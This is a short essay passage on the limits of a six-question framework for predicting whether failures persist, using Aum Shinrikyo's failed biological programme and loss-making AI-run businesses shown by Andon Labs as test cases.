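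The six questions were drawn up with hindsight, from cases whose outcomes were already known. Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 combinations of answers, far more than the number of cases, so it would be surprising if the questions didn't fit the cases. Knowing that somebody later removed a cause also makes it tempting to call that cause "easy to remove".

Even with this advantage, the questions don't always lead to the right prediction. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained staff and the freedom to keep trying, so someone using the questions would probably have expected its biological programme to succeed eventually, but it never did.

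A fairer test is to answer the questions before the outcome is known. The loss-making AI-run businesses that Andon Labs had on display in December 2026 are a suitable case. Their operators can see what went wrong, each failure costs little, and better models are on the way. Judged by the questions, these losses seem to be weak evidence about how such businesses will do in two years. If newer models are still losing money at similar businesses by then, the questions will have led us to mistake a lasting weakness for a temporary one.
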